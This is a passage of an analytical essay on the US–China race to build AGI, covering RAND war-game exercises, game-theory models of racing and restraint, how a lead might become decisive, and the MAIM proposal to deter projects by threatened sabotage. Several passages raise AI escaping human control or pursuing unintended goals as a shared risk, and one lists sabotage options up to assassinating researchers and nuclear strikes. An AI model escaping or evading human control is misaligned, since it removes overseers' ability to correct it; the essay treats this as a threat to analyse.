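Scenario writers settle some of the most disputed questions before an exercise begins. In Two Moonshots, China has a crash programme to build AGI, although the evidence that the real China wants such a programme is mixed. Players can doubt that the programme will succeed, but they still have to respond to it. In Robot Insurgency, RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control. The centre's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on catastrophic AI risk, though RAND says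 donors do not influence its findings.

RAND could run a better experiment by telling half of its groups that China was spending $200 billion on AGI, and the other half that it was spending the same amount on AI for factories and hospitals. If both halves recommended the same restrictions on China, the prospect of Chinese AGI would not be the reason for them. RAND's existing runs do not allow this comparison, partly because the team made small changes to Robot Insurgency as it went along. The team has proposed running the scenario again with new conditions, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly.

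The exercises are most reliable when they reveal a real gap in government preparation. If players cannot say how the government would check a company's claim to have built AGI, or whom it would call in Beijing about a rogue AI, they have found a problem that exists even if the crisis never happens. One exercise can reveal such a gap in an afternoon, whereas predicting what governments will do requires many more runs and more representative players.

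The arguments over Two Moonshots also show why it is hard to quantify the race, as RAND's mathematical papers do. Players with the same briefing disagreed about whether racing alone would lead to a better outcome than mutual restraint, and a model can't predict anything without an answer to that question.

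## Game theory models of the race

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In a race modeled this way, each country races no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, the one outcome in which neither country would gain by changing its choice alone.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. Each should hunt the stag only if he expects the other to help. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting rabbits separately, but both hunters prefer the stag.

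A treaty to end a prisoner's dilemma has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing cheats. In a stag hunt, each side will willingly keep the treaty as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Both games have an equilibrium in which everyone races, so watching the United States and China race does not reveal which game they are in. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the two countries to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, even though the enemies' haste is no evidence that the horses contain treasure.

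### Racing to the Precipice

An early model of an AI race came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

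score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and its safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0, if it values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

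Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team is 0.2 ahead of the next. The second team could still win by taking far fewer precautions, so the leader cuts its own until the second team no longer finds the risk worthwhile:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead would reduce that chance to 60%, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a country far ahead can be careful without losing the race. But halving the enmity would also reduce it to 60%.

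Knowing more about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous. The figures below apply the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to a case where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster: two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
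| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks because it cannot win otherwise. A team that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities have neither reason, and at the lower level of enmity they take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect the curse of too much information.

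Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. This is because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

The model caps enmity at 1, so it excludes a leader who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory and would have even more reason to take risks. It also assumes that somebody will build the AI, so the teams cannot all agree to stop. Each team chooses its precautions only once, so the teams cannot make an agreement and then check whether their rivals keep it.

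### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the harm from a disaster as a separate parameter with no upper limit. Two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B from using it. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

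Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. These numbers are invented, but they follow RAND's formulas. Each country's expected payoff is then:

| This country's choice | Rival uses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6 | 4 − c |
| **Accelerated** | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If c is 1, acceleration pays 7 instead of 6 against a cautious rival and 5 instead of 3 against an accelerating one. Both countries accelerate and get 5, although they could have had 6. If c is 3, acceleration pays only 5 against a cautious rival, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium too. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is:

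(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Here, accelerating raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than second place, so the gain is 2. If the cost is higher than 2, the countries are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a stag hunt.

Much of the argument about racing concerns one side of this inequality. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that c is higher than supporters of racing assume and that A − B may be lower. Distillation also lowers A − B, because a country that can copy the winner's AI loses less by coming second. If B rose from 2 to 7, the gain from accelerating would fall from 2 to 0.75, and a cost of 1 would be enough to make mutual caution stable. Anthropic's proposals to stop Chinese companies from copying American models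 would therefore give both countries more reason to race, even if they also lengthened the American lead.

China might value second place more than the United States does. If Chan is right that its leaders care most about adoption, they could get much of what they want by using AGI that someone else had built. China would then prefer caution if the United States was cautious, but it would still accelerate if the United States did, because accelerating is better by 2 in the right-hand column of the table, whatever the value of c. This result matches Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that American policy meant to win a race could start one.

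That column depends on the model's assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the risk created by the first, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge might be wrong. Suppose instead that the cost is 3 when one country accelerates and 6 when both do. Even against a rival that refused to stop, a country would then do better by staying out of the race, which would give it 1, than by joining, which would give it 0.

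### What repetition changes

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so the race can be modeled as a repeated game, which often makes cooperation easier. If both sides know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know, each may cooperate now because it fears retaliation later.

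AGI complicates this because building it ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a chance, which can be called q, that a round passes without AGI. In that case both countries collect the interim benefits of ordinary AI and choose again. If each country has to keep the same strategy throughout, mutual caution is stable when:

((1 − q) ÷ q) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is what a country earns in a round when both countries are cautious, and F is what it earns when it alone accelerates. If faster development brings in more customers, F is larger than C, which makes the condition hard to meet.

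The threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement to develop AGI cautiously. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries begin cautiously, and if either accelerates, both accelerate permanently. Suppose that a country earns 2 in a round of mutual caution, 1 when both accelerate and 3 when it accelerates alone. With these payoffs, the agreement lasts if the chance of AGI in each round is below 50% and fails if it is above 50%. The agreement is weaker when AGI is close because a country that cheats then gives up fewer rounds of cooperation.

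This makes it risky to put off an agreement until the last moment. If a round lasts about a year, the breaking point in this example falls within the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for the chance of AI beating top experts before 2028. RAND's model keeps the chance of AGI constant, but both governments may see it rising. If they expect the agreement to collapse next year, the threat of retaliation is already weaker this year.

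Retaliation also requires each country to notice when the other cheats, which is why Abraham and colleagues consider verification necessary. This need not contradict the curse of too much information, because the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. An inspector would reassure Washington by confirming that China was not running a forbidden training project, but might cause panic by reporting that China was a month from overtaking the United States.

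### Root's games of sabotage

A country can also improve its position by slowing its rival down, and some American strategists have proposed doing so. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a single game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

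Root then adds complications one at a time. AGI might produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the countries might play the game repeatedly, and one might attack first to stop the other from getting ahead. Each change makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Repetition has the opposite effect from what many people would expect from the theory of repeated games. This may be because advantages accumulate, so a country that lets its rival grow faster this year faces a stronger rival next year and may not be able to punish it.

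Cooperation becomes possible only in the final version, where Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. A 2% annual chance of catastrophe can look tolerable in any one year, but it adds up to about 18% over ten years.

Root has in mind cooperation on nonproliferation, meaning that the two countries would try to keep dangerous AI away from others. They could do this while continuing to race, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons while building thousands of their own. Such an agreement would be less demanding for each government than a pause, but it would not stop either of them from losing control of its own AI.

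### The case for a stag hunt

In the August 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen argued that people should stop calling the race a prisoner's dilemma. The post was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had pointed out that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back could not retaliate in time. Ash concluded that deterrence would work only if the chance of disaster was "well north of 50%".

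In Papenhausen's model, let winning be worth 1, losing −1, disaster −9, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence 0. Let p be the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster. If both countries build, each is equally likely to win.

| Outcome for one country | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | 0.5 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
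| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

A country that builds alone gets (1 − p) − 9p. At 5%, this is 0.5, which is better than the 0 it would get if neither country built. Building is also better if the rival builds, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worth −1, and each country prefers to wait if the other waits. Each still prefers to build if the other does, which makes it a stag hunt. The change comes at:

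p = W ÷ (W + |D|)

W is the value of winning and |D| is the size of the loss from disaster. If W is 1 and |D| is 9, the game changes when the risk of disaster reaches 10%. Ash's threshold of 50% would be right only if a disaster were as bad as winning is good. If it were 99 times as bad, a 1% risk would be enough to change the game.

Many experts, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% thought the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 10%. But p in the model is the chance of disaster if somebody builds superintelligence, and people answering such questions often have something broader in mind.

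W is just as uncertain. A reader of the post suggested that a leader might hope to live almost forever by winning, because superintelligence could cure ageing. If such a leader valued victory at 9 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 50%. Papenhausen replied that company chiefs might think this way but most people in government probably did not.

The formula compares building alone with neither side building, and nobody loses to a rival in either case, so the value of losing does not appear in it. But that value greatly affects how much trust an agreement needs. With the numbers above and p at 20%, a country should wait if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will wait. If losing were worth −3 instead of −1, it would need to be 62% sure. With losing back at −1 and p at 12%, it would need to be about 81% sure. When p is just above the threshold, an agreement is possible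 in theory but would fail unless each government had very good evidence that the other would wait.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls this kind of game a "trust dilemma". In its example, the United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. The example treats a Chinese success as no better than a loss of control. If the United States only wants to avoid those outcomes, it should build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make waiting the better choice.

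### When the rival is already racing

David Tan, a finance scholar, doubts that greater danger would stop a race once it had begun. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a shared disaster harms a country equally whether it or its rival causes the disaster, so the harm cancels out when the country decides whether to deploy its AI first.

Papenhausen's numbers give the same result if the rival is certain to build. At a p of 20%, a country gets −1.8 by building and −2.6 by waiting, a difference of 0.8. If the payoff from disaster were −900 instead of −9, the country would get −180 by building and −180.8 by waiting, still a difference of 0.8. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. He also expects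 smaller disasters to have little effect as warnings, because they leave the prize for winning intact.

Tan and Papenhausen disagree more about whether a country should assume its rival will race than about the mathematics. Tan notes that RAND's model describes countries that have not yet committed to racing, while his own describes countries already in the race. In late 2026, the United States and China are somewhere in between. Their companies are racing, but the governments still have time to respond to each other before anyone has to decide whether to deploy a superintelligence. At this stage, a smaller disaster could persuade each government that the other was now willing to stop, even if the prize for winning stayed the same.

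The cancellation also depends on the risk staying the same when a second country joins. Suppose China would face a 10% chance of disaster if it built superintelligence at its own pace, but American competition would make both countries careless and raise the chance to 20%. The United States would then get −1.8 whether it waited or raced. If competition raised the risk any further, waiting would be better even if China kept going.

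Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make whoever causes a disaster legally liable for both countries' losses, because each country otherwise considers only its own. This could influence companies, but no court could reliably enforce it against the United States or China, and no one would be left to collect damages after human extinction. The second is to share the benefits of winning. If the winner gave up so much that coming second was just as good, neither country would gain by rushing. Aschenbrenner also wanted to offer China a share of the benefits, but only after an American victory was certain. An offer made that late would not reduce China's reasons to race beforehand, and Beijing would have to trust a country that no longer needed its cooperation.

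### Different fears

All these calculations assume that the two countries agree about the danger. If the United States puts p at 5% and China puts it at 20%, with Papenhausen's other payoffs unchanged, the United States builds regardless of what China does. China would prefer that neither country built, but it builds too because it expects the less worried United States to go ahead.

Both governments must be worried, and each must also know that the other is. A statement of concern is weak evidence because a government that only wanted its rival to slow down would say the same thing. The warning in *Qiushi* about AI escaping human control could reflect real fear in Beijing, but an American official who suspects a trick would need stronger evidence, such as China giving up a valuable training run that a government unconcerned about the risk would want to continue.

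### A leader and a follower

The models so far treat the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one country a head start and ask when each would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

A country that races accepts a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. In return it gains 0.15 in effective capability over a rival that pauses. A pause removes the risk but does not end the contest, since one country still builds superintelligence eventually. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

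1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead ÷ σ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With a lead of 0.2 and a σ of 0.1, the leader has an 88% chance of winning. If it pauses while the follower races, its chance falls to 62%.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds", depending on how bad a disaster would be. In Preemption both countries race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust they face a stag hunt, and in Subversion the leader pauses but the follower races. The table below applies their formulas to an all-or-nothing contest, in which a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 0.

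| Loss from a disaster | Countries start equal | One country leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead can therefore make a moratorium harder or easier. At a loss of 3, the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, but the follower has a 12% chance of winning if it pauses and 38% if it races. At a loss of 5, the follower no longer wants to take the risk, and the leader's caution removes the need for trust. Anthropic's claim that a large American lead would help safety talks is right at a loss of 5 but wrong at a loss of 3.

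Friendlier relations could change the first case. If the winner shared some of the benefits or did not threaten the loser, a safe defeat could be worth 0.3 instead of 0, and the follower would then also pause at a loss of 3.

The model makes a moratorium look attractive partly because it assumes that pausing eliminates the danger. If a pause let researchers reduce the risk only from 15% to 10%, both countries would give up less by racing. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite opinion polls, Britain's 2023 international AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order of the same year. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern does not always grow.

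### Several companies and hidden progress

The United States is not really a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and domestic rivalries can push a country towards choices that harm it in the long run. A treaty would also have to restrain several American companies that fear one another. A company that was 90% sure of each of four rivals keeping an agreement would be only about 66% sure that all four would.

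Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking companies could slow down without a government forcing them to. The paper came out in September, soon after Amodei called for "pacing the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to an all-out race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The companies face no risk until the best AI gets ahead of safety research, and the risk then grows with the size of that lead.

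If two companies start level with safety research, both do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing when:

annual risk from racing ≥ (1 − speed of safety research) × annual profit growth from racing

The speed of safety research is a fraction of the companies' top speed, and the risk is an average that accounts for how the danger changes over time. If racing together would raise each company's profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, pacing is better for both once the risk from racing exceeds about 10% a year. Even then, pacing is not necessarily stable, because a company might gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but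 the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

In the pacing strategy, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond safety research and waits while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. A pause in the US–China race might work the same way, with American companies waiting while Chinese ones continued. This would be reasonable in the model because the most advanced AI creates the danger, so the follower adds none until it passes the leader. Such a pause would be very hard to defend in Washington, where the size of the American lead is a common measure of success.

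Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. In another version of the model, a company's new abilities stay secret for a fixed time before it deploys them. The longer the delay, the further a company that cheats can get before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made a race safer, but their teams could not change course after seeing the others' actions. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, so pacing depends on their being able to see each other's progress. Anthropic and OpenAI already have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and neither can easily tell how advanced the other's are.

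## What the first country would gain and how its rival might respond

To work out when a country should race, a game theorist must first assume how much winning is worth. In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes approached that question by assuming that AGI already existed or was about to arrive, then considering how it would change the balance of power between the United States and China. He describes his method as informed speculation.

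### Five ways to gain or lose power

Stokes proposes five effects that AGI could have. It could speed up a country's economic growth, increase its influence over the information people see worldwide, and give it new military capabilities. AGI could also escape control on a large scale, or have political effects that strengthen one country and weaken another.

AGI's effects on growth, information and weapons would mostly favour the country that had it. But an AI that escaped control could harm both countries, whichever built it, and the political effects of AGI could hurt the winner. If the United States won and its AGI put millions of Americans out of work, the government might have little money or attention left for competing with China. CNAS therefore wants programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

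Being first matters more for some of these mechanisms than for others. A six-month lead would add little to economic growth, since a new factory can take longer than that to build, but it could give the leading country enough time to break into its rival's computer networks.

Stokes also examines four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. The September dispute over whether AGI had arrived suggests that the two governments might disagree about which phase they were in. The most dangerous time is probably when one country is on the verge, because its rival can still stop the project and may not get another chance. CNAS recommends that the United States use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.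 Stokes has said that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. China could make the same plans and has more reason to, because the United States is ahead.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, take a wider view of who might gain. They wrote eight scenarios for RAND and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose scenarios that would have large effects rather than those that were most likely. They list the assumptions behind each scenario so that officials can watch for signs that an assumption is failing.

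The scenarios vary in two ways: whether one actor or several lead the development of AGI, and who gains power from it.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

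In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to deny the other chips and research, but both develop roughly equivalent AGI. They compete to make other countries dependent on their systems, and they deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines that could start a war by accident around Taiwan or in the South China Sea. The scenario assumes that AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. China never overtakes the United States, but Pavel and colleagues still count this outcome as a gain for America's adversaries and a loss for the United States, because they compare each country's power with what it had before AGI.

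In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI turns out to be much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government controls the technology directly instead of letting it spread. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. This scenario requires the United States to maintain control of its AI, prevent theft, keep China short of chips and avoid serious disruption at home. The required lead is longer than the three to nine months that separated the two countries' best public models in late 2026, though Anthropic thinks stricter controls could achieve a lead in this range. The comparison with the 1990s is imperfect because America's main rival had collapsed by then, whereas China in this scenario would be losing ground but still have nuclear weapons.

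The Corked Bottle scenario begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Governments respond with a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors check their data centres. The United States and China both sign, but secretly continue at a slower pace while watching each other for suspicious scientific breakthroughs or bursts of economic growth. Pavel and colleagues classify this as a halt, although development only slows. Even so, the treaty keeps AGI away from terrorists and other unaccountable groups. This outcome depends on the accident happening early enough and on AGI still requiring more resources than most groups have.

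Chip controls keep China behind in The New '90s. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, they help convince Beijing that it is about to fall behind permanently, and Beijing threatens to take Taiwan by force. American officials could carry out the same policy equally well and get very different results, depending on what China's leaders expected an American AGI to do.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

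Scholars call an advantage large enough to let a country dominate all others a decisive strategic advantage. The most persuasive argument that AGI could provide one rests on the pace of invention rather than on any particular weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country with superhuman AI scientists would keep developing and fielding new technology faster than its rivals. They expect this to follow from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors and people no longer slow it down.

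Many AI researchers consider a large speed-up plausible. More than half of those in a 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, as Rendall and colleagues report. If the leader reaches this speed first and the follower continues at the old pace until it catches up to that point, then:

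technology gap = lead in time × speed-up

| Lead | Gap if progress is 10 times as fast | Gap if progress is 40 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 9 months | 7.5 years | 30 years |
| 24 months | 20 years | 80 years |

Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War as his model of a decisive advantage, estimating that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If research sped up tenfold, the United States would need a two-year lead to get 20 years ahead of China. Its public lead in late 2026 would produce a gap of at most seven and a half years. For that lead to be decisive by this standard, research would have to speed up by much more than ten times, or the lead would have to grow. It might grow, because the leader has more chips for its automated researchers and could use its AI to disrupt the follower's work. But this calculation also assumes that weapons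 research speeds up as much as AI research, even though engineers would still have to build and test the weapons.

A lead could also become permanent without an explosion in AI ability. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which provides experience for improving the AI and profits for buying more hardware. Copying by the trailing economy narrows the gaps.

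A much simpler version of the model shows how small differences can change the outcome. If the leader's profits and experience widen the gap by 20% a year and copying narrows it by 30%, only about 35% of the original gap remains after ten years. If the two percentages are swapped, the gap grows to 2.6 times its original size. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations of the full model with different assumptions and found that the gap shrank in some and grew in others, so a permanent advantage is possible but far from certain.

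Sytsma also found that a follower does much better by acting while the gap is small. It can still delay or prevent a lead that comes from investment and wide use, but it can do little once an intelligence explosion is under way. That gives the follower a reason to act before it is sure of the danger. The model probably overstates how good the leader's position would be, because it assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and never escapes control.

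China's emphasis on adoption looks more ambitious under this model, because a country that built AGI second but adopted it faster could gain more of the experience and profits that compound.

### Why the lead might not last

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make products. He also thinks subjects such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. If he is right, neither country would reach a single moment when it could dominate the other.

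METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI has sped up research gradually so far. This only weakly supports Mazarr, because an intelligence explosion would also start gradually. His argument about factories and laboratories is stronger, because it would hold even if AI itself improved very quickly.

The follower could also copy the leader, for instance by stealing its models. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead, because they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion may widen that gap. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that China might remain uncompetitive even with the same models, because it has less computing power to run them. Theft would therefore narrow an American lead in model ability more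 than a lead in research.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning a technological lead into conquest. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even an attack that destroyed 95% of a thousand warheads would leave 50, enough to make invasion unsafe.

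Rendall and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They cite a comparison between people guessing whether it could and gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain about Fearon's conclusion, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike would work.

Even if Fearon is right and nuclear weapons would protect China from invasion, it could still lose customers and allies to an American economy growing several times as fast. China's leaders might tolerate that kind of decline, as other governments have, but they would have much more reason to use force if they expected an American AGI to end their rule.

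### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do. A country might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position in Mushroom Cloud Computing with Japan's in 1941, when its government faced American sanctions and chose war over decline. They acknowledge that China's nuclear weapons and foreign trade could make its leaders more cautious.

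In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and the AI might threaten everyone if it didn't. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage countries from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

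In nuclear deterrence, each country avoids attacking because the other would retaliate. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, a country attacks its rival's AI project before the project is finished, without waiting to be attacked. It does not need to admit responsibility, because sabotage can stop a project even if no one knows who did it.

Delaney lists what China might do to an American project, in order of severity:

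- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- covert sabotage, such as cutting cables or damaging grid connections
- assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies
- nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the country

He divides the prediction that sabotage would restrain the United States into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down if that happened. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

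The same figures give a 42% chance that China carries out effective sabotage, including a 17% chance that the United States still refuses to back down. Refusal would not necessarily mean a world war, since the Americans might move their computers underground instead. Still, effective sabotage would fail to lead to restraint about two times in five. Delaney's percentages are personal judgements, but they show that someone can think each step more likely than not and still doubt that deterrence would work.

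### Detection, red lines and escalation

The plan requires each country to know what its rival is doing. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis writes that outsiders must be able to detect a level of AI progress at which stopping a project would prevent superintelligence. He worries that the final stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could provide earlier warning.

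Lack of access may be a bigger problem for a rival than lack of time. Epoch AI could estimate the size of Horinger from satellite images, but the images do not show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to design a new model. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, had to guess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Chinese intelligence would probably have to make the same judgement with less information before China decided whether to risk a war over it.

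A second difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, and agree that "AGI" would be too vague a line. Delaney objects that automation increases gradually, so a country could keep adding chips and removing human supervision without taking a step large enough to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

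That example helps their case less than it seems to, because both sides would know that a blackout had happened. Two governments could examine the same AI laboratory and still disagree about whether people were directing its research. As a partial solution, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country could begin with minor sabotage to show that it thinks its rival has gone too far. But the rival would have to recognise the sabotage as a message, which is hard if the attacker denies it or if the damage looks like an ordinary software failure.

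Mazarr worries most about escalation. He and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller have argued that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They fear that each would watch the other with an "intensity verging on paranoia". They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country that stops its AI programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged.

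This last objection is stronger for cyberattacks than for missile strikes. A country that stopped voluntarily would keep its data centres and could use them for ordinary AI, but a missile strike would destroy them. It is less clear how many targets an attacker would have to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are expensive, hot and difficult to put underground, so a few strikes might stop one project. But China would have to stop several American companies, which could move work to other sites.

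Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They have a point, since China could consider sabotage without Americans proposing it. But the precedents for attacking a rival's technology are not very reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and Pavel and colleagues cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Trying to make sabotage an accepted practice between nuclear powers could lead to more attacks, even if each one were less surprising.

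The most promising parts of the proposal are the measures that could replace sabotage. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from the centre that Hendrycks directs, calls for clear rules on escalation, openness about AI infrastructure and data centres built away from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of attack would persuade governments to accept inspections, which could later replace spying. MAIM would then closely resemble an arms control treaty with a means of enforcement.

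### Riding out the race

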